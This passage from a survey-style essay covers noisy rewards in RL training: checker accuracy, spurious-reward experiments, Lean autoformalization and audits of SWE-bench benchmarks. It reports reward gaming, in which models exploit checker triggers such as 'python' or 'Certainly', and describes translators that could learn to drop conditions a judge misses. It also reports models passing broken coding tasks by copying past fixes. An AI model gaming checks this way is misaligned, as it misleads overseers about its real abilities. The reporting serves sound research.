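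Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and evaluated it on 90 others with accurate tests. Its programs' average score was 0.487 before training and rose to 0.890 late in training with clean rewards. With probability *p*, the team then reversed every test result for a whole group of programs. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is 1 − 2*p* times the clean one.

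Up to *p* = 20%, the model finished within one percentage point of the clean result, and at 30% it was two points behind. At 40% it did much worse. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss may be larger than the average.

Reversing results for individual programs lowered the final score more than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the score was 0.863 with individual reversals, 0.883 with group reversals and 0.884 without noise. One likely reason is that an isolated error creates a false difference between answers in the same group. If all eight answers to the pens problem are right and the checker wrongly rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.6, while the other seven get about +0.4. If the whole group were reversed, all eight rewards would still be equal and the model would learn nothing from them.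 Only two runs tested individual errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Wrong keys and errors a model can exploit

An error in the answer key affects the reward every time the model attempts the problem. If the key for the pens problem lists 64 instead of 54, the checker rewards the two solutions that reached 64 and penalises the three that reached 54. The TPR on that problem is then zero, so *J* can't be positive there, however accurate the checker is on other problems.

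Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this with a mathematics dataset of "incorrect" answers that other researchers had collected from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Eight of the first 20 answers they inspected were right. After removing 16.4% of the dataset, they had 12,769 problems with wrong answer keys. The model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower when trained on these than when trained on correct keys, and no better than when rewarded only for putting its final answer in the required box.

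Zhu and Kang also examined human errors in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They reviewed 600 examples and corrected the 372 that contained mistakes. Across five models, training on the original 600 gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected set.

Some checker errors become more frequent during training because the model learns to cause them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) introduced such errors into checkers for arithmetic tasks. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, a model trained with an accurate checker solved 85.6% of the problems at the first attempt. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model ended at 0.6%. When it instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because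 the model gained too little by using it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that neither the overall error rate nor *J* predicts such outcomes well. Wei's "low noise" criterion would therefore have to specify the kind of noise. A checker with many random errors may do less harm than one with a single rare error that the model can reproduce.

Noise also depends on the solver. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers when the solver is stronger. A June 2026 paper by the Qwen team, which *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026) quotes, similarly argues that in training programming agents, no fixed reward stays effective as the model becomes more capable, so the verifier has to improve along with it.

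### How accurate the checkers are

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key by fixed rules. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers it accepts are right, according to Gupta and Joshi, but on average it accepts only 86–93% of the right answers. For general science questions, where the same answer can take many forms, that share drops to 35–58%. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were right. Acceptance also varies widely with the checker's settings, from 53.8% to 95.2% across four configurations of common checkers tested on the same set of rewritten but mathematically identical answers.

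A language model can recognise more of these variants, but it also tends to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The rule-based checker's *J* is about 0.90 and the language model's is about 0.50. A language model can also be too strict. In another test, one reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

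Verifiers that run tests usually err by accepting wrong solutions, because a few tests can't cover every case. However, tests written by a language model often reject correct programs.

A more accurate checker doesn't always produce a much better model. Gupta and Joshi describe one that was far more accurate than a widely used rule-based tool but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. The checker made a bigger difference in Plesner and colleagues' programming experiment, where the best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter language model predicted the test results, and 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model did.

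If a trainer knows the error rates, it's possible to correct the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / *J*

With a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.1, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets about −0.17. Correct answers then average a reward of 1 and wrong answers average 0. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this correction, so the team corrects the rewards after rescaling. Another version needs only the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, which the team estimates by sending a sample of rejected answers to a small language model.

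Gupta and Joshi report that, with real checkers, these corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. The corrections rely on the assumption that errors occur at one rate for all right answers and at another for all wrong answers. The correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, where the errors depended on the question.

### Improvement from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic doubt about what the checker contributes in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. The model had scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

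| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the right answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer the model had given | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

If random rewards work almost as well as rewards for correct answers, a higher score after RLVR doesn't show that the model learned from the checker. But the result depends heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo models. They also helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. Gains there ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points for rewards other than the one for correct answers.

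Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. It solved 60.9% of problems with code and 28.0% without it. During training, the share of solutions with code rose from 65% to over 90% under the spurious rewards. This increase can explain only part of the improvement. If the two success rates stayed the same, a rise to 90% would add about 8 points. Even if the model wrote code every time, it would solve only 60.9% of problems, compared with the roughly 71% it reached with random rewards.

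The effect has several competing explanations. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits the size of each update. Clipping can strengthen the model's habits from pre-training even if the rewards carry no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds the bias from clipping too small to act as a signal, and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family as well.

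*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could complete the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) follows up on this idea by searching Qwen models for the layers through which training brings out memorised answers.

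The starting score may also be misleadingly low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reported gains from reinforcement learning, including these, are often measured against a baseline that better prompting would have raised. Shao and colleagues themselves found that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise the untrained model's score considerably.

Zhu and Kang found that some of the answers labeled "incorrect" were right, which affects the reward for wrong answers but not the random reward. None of the explanations has settled the matter. A test of verifier's law therefore needs a control group with random rewards, models from several families, and problems newer than the models.

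### Tasks without an exact answer key

When no reference answer is available, the trainer can use the model's most common answer instead. Even if that answer is wrong, many of the rewards can be correct, because the checker still rejects other wrong answers. Suppose the model answers the pens problem with 64, 64, 54, 44, 204, 354, 30 and 12, so the trainer uses 64 as the reference answer. The checker wrongly rewards the two 64s and wrongly rejects the correct answer, 54, but it correctly rejects the other five. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

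The benefit may not last, because training makes the majority answer more common. Fewer answers then disagree with it, and a wrong majority misleads the model more often. In one longer run, the share of correct rewards fell from 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

Checking is also difficult when the reference answer can be worded in many ways. RLPR avoids a separate checker by rewarding a response according to the probability that the model being trained assigns to the reference answer given that response. On general questions, this reward scored a right response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model-based one. Such methods still give too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference.

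Many useful tasks have no single right answer. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, trains models on such tasks by scoring responses against a list of criteria, called a rubric. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might include recommending emergency care and mentioning the warning signs. A language model judges each criterion, and the reward combines these judgments. The reward is continuous, as Wei wanted, because a response can meet some criteria and miss others.

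Reference answers are still useful here for writing the rubric. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, models trained with rubrics written using reference answers scored 35.9, compared with 32.0 for models trained with rubrics written without them.

Later work has tested how well models judge the individual items. On the harder half of a set of disputed items, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%. Errors can also accumulate during training. With a weak judge supervising on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet grew from 39% to 65%.

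A strong judge showed no such trend, but the rubric could still be wrong. Training had raised the rubric score, yet when judges compared responses without seeing the rubric, they preferred the original model's responses to the trained model's on 78.4% of the prompts. Grading the same criteria more accurately wouldn't have fixed that.

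## Turning a task into one that a machine can check

No fast procedure can confirm a proof written in English, so such a proof is not a certificate. But a person or a model can rewrite it in a formal language, and a program can then check every line. A programmer can also add tests to a coding task that came without any. A task converted in either way can serve for RLVR. However, the program checks only what the formal statement or the tests express, so someone still has to make sure these match the original task.

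### From an English sentence to a checked proof

Autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a formal language, starts from an informal statement such as "For every natural number, there is a larger odd number." A model translates this into a formal statement, and the same model or another writes a formal proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the result could be:

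```
theorem larger_odd : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ m : Nat, n < m ∧ m % 2 = 1 :=
  fun n => ⟨2 * n + 1, by omega, by omega⟩
```

The formal statement runs from ∀ to :=. It means that for every natural number n there is a larger natural number m that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2. The second line is the proof, which sets m to 2n + 1 and then calls `omega`, a Lean procedure for whole-number arithmetic, once to show that 2n + 1 is larger than n and once to show that it is odd.

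`omega` produces a detailed proof, and the kernel, a small program, checks each step against fixed rules of logic. If `omega` or the model that called it makes a mistake, the kernel will reject any resulting proof of a false theorem, unless the kernel itself has a fault.

Replacing ∧ ("and") with an arrow ("if … then") gives a different theorem:

```
theorem not_larger_odd : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ m : Nat, n < m → m % 2 = 1 :=
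  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

Now the statement is that for every n there is an m such that if m is larger than n, then m is odd. Zero is never larger than n, so it meets this condition without being odd. Lean compiles the theorem and the kernel accepts the proof, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an odd number larger than n.

The same slip can make a hard problem look solved. If the last condition is "m and m + 2 are both prime", the version with the arrow still has a one-line proof, but the version with ∧ is the twin prime conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove for more than a century.

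*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses a subtler case, the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." One plausible Lean translation is false because it includes the empty set, where a function has no maximum. A faithful translation has to add the condition that the set is nonempty, which the English sentence omits. Another plausible translation is trivially true and has nothing to do with the theorem. A successful proof doesn't show whether the translation was faithful or trivial.

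*The Faithfulness Gap* predicts that trivial translations will be the most common failure in practice, because they remain provable. Suppose, for example, that 810 of 1,000 translated statements are faithful but hard, and a model can prove 10% of them. The other 190 are unfaithful, and the model can prove half of them because many are trivial. It then proves 81 faithful statements and 95 unfaithful ones, so more than half of the proved theorems are unfaithful, even though fewer than a fifth of the translations were.

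Problems that ask for an answer need an extra step, because a theorem has to be a statement. To formalise "Find the smallest positive integer with exactly 12 divisors", the translator has to include a candidate answer, for example "60 has exactly 12 divisors, and no smaller positive integer does". A Lean proof of this statement rules out the 59 smaller numbers as well as confirming that 60 has 12 divisors, whereas the answer 60 alone proves very little.

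### How often translations are faithful

Wu and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to translate mathematics into a machine-checkable language with large language models in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022). They gave Google's PaLM and OpenAI's Codex a few examples and had them translate competition problems into the language of Isabelle, an older proof checker. Codex correctly translated 25.3% of a sample from MATH, a figure that *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) uses as its starting point. Codex often failed on ordinary phrases. According to the survey *Thinking Machines* (2025), for example, it often couldn't connect "the greatest possible value" with Isabelle's terms for a maximum.

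Later systems do much better. *Safe* (2025) translated 43,652 steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean, and 30,809 of the translations, about 71%, followed Lean's syntax. GPT-4o-mini judged 80.9% of those to be well aligned with the original step. If its judgments were right, about 57% of all the steps had a translation that was both syntactically valid and faithful. For two other collections of Lean statements, *Safe* cites alignment rates of 72% and 93.5%. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap*, 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the original.

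These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the texts differ in difficulty and the studies judged faithfulness differently. The choice of judge alone can affect the result more than the choice of system. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) found that changing the judge could shift the reported share of faithful translations by 25 percentage points or more for some methods. It also reports that researchers had never compared the common measures on a large scale.

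### Ways of checking a translation

The cheapest check is to see whether Lean compiles the code. This rejects malformed statements, but it accepts both theorems about odd numbers.

A stricter check has Lean try to prove that the translation is equivalent to a reference translation written by an expert. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) reports that this rejects some correct translations because they are formulated differently from the reference. A more powerful prover could instead accept incorrect translations, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. It could show that `larger_odd` and `not_larger_odd` are equivalent by proving each of them separately. The check is informative only if the prover has to get from one statement to the other in simple steps.

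*SHADOWBENCH* instead tests a translation against a set of auxiliary theorems. A faithful translation should imply some of these theorems and follow from others. For example, `larger_odd` implies that some odd number is larger than 10. `not_larger_odd` implies only that some number is odd if it is larger than 10, which is true of zero because zero is not larger than 10. The tests agreed with experts 98.8% of the time, the highest rate among these methods, but this depends on having a complete set of auxiliary theorems for each problem. Testing only the theorems that a translation should imply still lets some unfaithful translations through.

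Other programs look for contradictory assumptions or for a counterexample to the formal statement. A counterexample search would expose the false translation about compact sets, because the statement fails on the empty set. But it can't detect a statement that is true but irrelevant, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) concludes that finding many of the defects in Lean benchmarks still requires understanding what the statement means.

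Researchers often ask a language model to compare an English text with its Lean translation. *CriticLean* (2025) tells the model to ignore the proof and judge only what the Lean statement explicitly expresses. *FaithSieve*, which checks translations of single proof steps, has the model score several aspects separately. A translation that proves the converse or assumes what it should prove fails, whatever its other scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) changes details of the English text, such as a number, and uses a judge to check whether the Lean code reflects the change.

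A model judge becomes less trustworthy when the translator trains against it. *MathForm* (2026) uses the same prompt to select its training data, reward the translator and evaluate the result. If the judge tends to overlook missing conditions, for example, the translator could learn to omit conditions without lowering its evaluation score.

### Seven hundred manuscripts, some with Lean proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

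OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions. A proof assistant's kernel would reject a step with a wrong sign, so catching the error would not depend on a human referee noticing it.

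Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formally verified proof. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but was concerned about those without Lean verification, which made up more than half.

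In August, OpenAI published ten results that filled 249 pages, each with a Lean proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*). On 10 October, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is a much smaller job than refereeing the proofs, because a reader who trusts the kernel can skip the arguments and read only the formal statements and any new definitions they use. But the model that found the arguments also formalised them, so a misunderstanding of the problem could have affected both.

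Formalising a proof can now take less time than finding it. For the result on the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI announced in September, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

The checking software also has to run properly. On the Lean community's forum, Rute, Baksys and Dos Santos (2025) examined model-written proofs that a paper had presented as complete. Some contained a command that makes Lean search for the next step, and others left intermediate claims unproved. A different checking server found no error in one of these proofs but marked it as incomplete.

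A solver might also prove a slightly different theorem from the one it was supposed to. To prevent this, Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files", which fix the formal statement in advance and leave only the proof blank. He cautions that the statement in the file could still be a mistranslation.

### How generated tests work

A test for a program consists of an input and a check on the output. To generate tests, a language model or a simple program first produces many inputs. A trusted reference solution then supplies the expected outputs. If there is no reference solution, a model can predict the expected outputs, or the tester can use the most common output among many candidate programs.

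Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, but a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. A candidate program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and 2000, and the wrong one for 1900.

Testers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. This program has a single line, so any test gives complete coverage, but only three years in every 400 reveal the error. Testing 100 random years finds it 53% of the time. A tester who thinks of trying 1900 finds it at once. High coverage therefore doesn't rule out a false pass, in which a wrong program passes every test.

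A false failure occurs when a correct program fails a test. The expected output may be wrong, or the test may require a detail that the task left open, such as answering "True" rather than "yes". False failures accumulate over many tests, as false alarms do over a long solution. If each expected output has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a correct program passes 100 tests only 37% of the time. More tests raise the true negative rate, but they lower the true positive rate unless the expected outputs are reliable.

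EvalPlus, a 2023 project, showed that many incorrect programs can pass a small set of tests. It used a language model to write some inputs for HumanEval's programming problems, then altered them automatically to produce about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval originally had. Models' measured pass rates fell by up to 19–29%, depending on how many attempts they had.

*HardTests* (2025) generates tests for competition programming, where even a program that gives the right answers can fail by being too slow. Some inputs are designed to break plausible but wrong or inefficient programs, and the expected outputs come from solutions known to be correct. When used to judge programs written by language models, its tests had 11.3 percentage points higher precision than existing tests, and the share of correct programs they accepted was 17.5 percentage points higher. So better tests can reduce both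 false acceptances and false rejections, at least when a correct solution is available.

### Two audits of software benchmarks

Competition problems come with a precise description of the output, but ordinary software tasks usually don't. OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks show how hard such tasks are to test fairly. Both benchmarks take tasks from the history of real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the program from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old program and passes once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works.

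SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks, which OpenAI kept from 1,699 after three experts had reviewed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported on the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the newer SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement.

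| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public part) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Tasks found to be flawed | At least 59.4% of the 138, or 82 | 200 by AI agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 27% and 34% |

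The 59.4% doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. But even if all the other tasks were sound, about one in six tasks in the benchmark would be flawed, more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated earlier. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

Most of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified lead to false failures. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular way of writing the solution. In one task, they import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three faults that the original developers had repaired together.

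An audit of tasks that models fail is unlikely to find many false passes. The SWE-bench Pro audit also covered false passes, and for 9.4% of the benchmark, the problem engineers named most often was that the tests were too weak. Epoch AI similarly says that code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified might still introduce bugs that no test covers.

A narrow test can also reward a model for remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Those passes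 may come from weak tests, lucky guesses or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI attributes many of the flaws to the tests' original purpose. Developers wrote the tests to confirm a particular fix, often after long discussions with each other, rather than to define what every acceptable solution must do.

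### Whether the specification is easier to check

Building a checker is worthwhile only if someone can check the specification more reliably, or with less effort, than the answers. Mathematical specifications have the advantage of being short relative to the answers, since a one-line statement can have a 50-page proof. Software has less of this advantage, because a full set of tests can be longer than the program.

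One specification also works for every answer to the same task. If checking the tests takes as much work as checking ten programs, using them saves work once there are more than ten programs to judge. But a flaw in the specification affects every one of those judgements.

Models may find errors in specifications particularly hard to notice because many are omissions, such as a missing condition in a theorem or a missing test. Verifiers also tend to overlook missing cases in written solutions. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro provides some evidence that models miss omissions. Its AI agents could run the tests, inspect the code and study failed attempts, and a researcher reviewed their findings. The agents' review identified weak tests as the problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with 9.4% in the engineers' review, the largest difference between the two. Overall, the agents' review found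 200 of the 286 flagged tasks broken, compared with 249 for the engineers.

The audit doesn't show whether the agents would have judged the submitted programs any better. The engineers may have been too strict as well, and both reviews covered only tasks that the automatic filter had already flagged. In mathematics, the choice of judge has a large effect, which suggests that at least some model judges are unreliable. *SHADOWBENCH* agreed closely with experts because it relied on theorems that a program could test, not on a model's impression of the translation.

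A direct test would compare how well a model checks Lean statements and English proofs, using theorems that have both a faithful Lean translation and a known English proof. The experimenter would remove a necessary condition from some of the statements and a necessary step from some of the proofs, then ask the same model to find each kind of flaw. Higher balanced accuracy on the statements would mean that formalising the problem had made the model's checking task easier.

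### Tasks that resist conversion

Some tasks are hard to make machine-checkable because people can't state in advance what they want. A customer may discover what a website should do only by using a first version, so tests written beforehand will miss some requirements and get others wrong. This is close to Timbs's objection that compilers and tests don't show whether a system is the right one.

Other tasks depend on facts outside the formal system. Someone can write "this diet lowers blood pressure" as a precise claim with a threshold and a time limit, but no proof will settle it, and measuring the result still takes years. A program can check a historical fact against a database, but only if someone has entered the right fact, so the conversion moves the work to that person.

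Formal proof also covers only part of what mathematicians value. A Lean proof can't establish that a result is new or that the question was important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts "AI garbage" because of how they were written, a fault that a kernel can't detect. In a new area of research, the translator may also have to write formal definitions before stating the theorem, and any of these definitions can be wrong.

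For essays, advice and much professional work, a rubric can stand in for a formal specification, but a person or a model still has to judge most of its items. In GDPVal, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts write the tasks, and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole rather than item by item. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.
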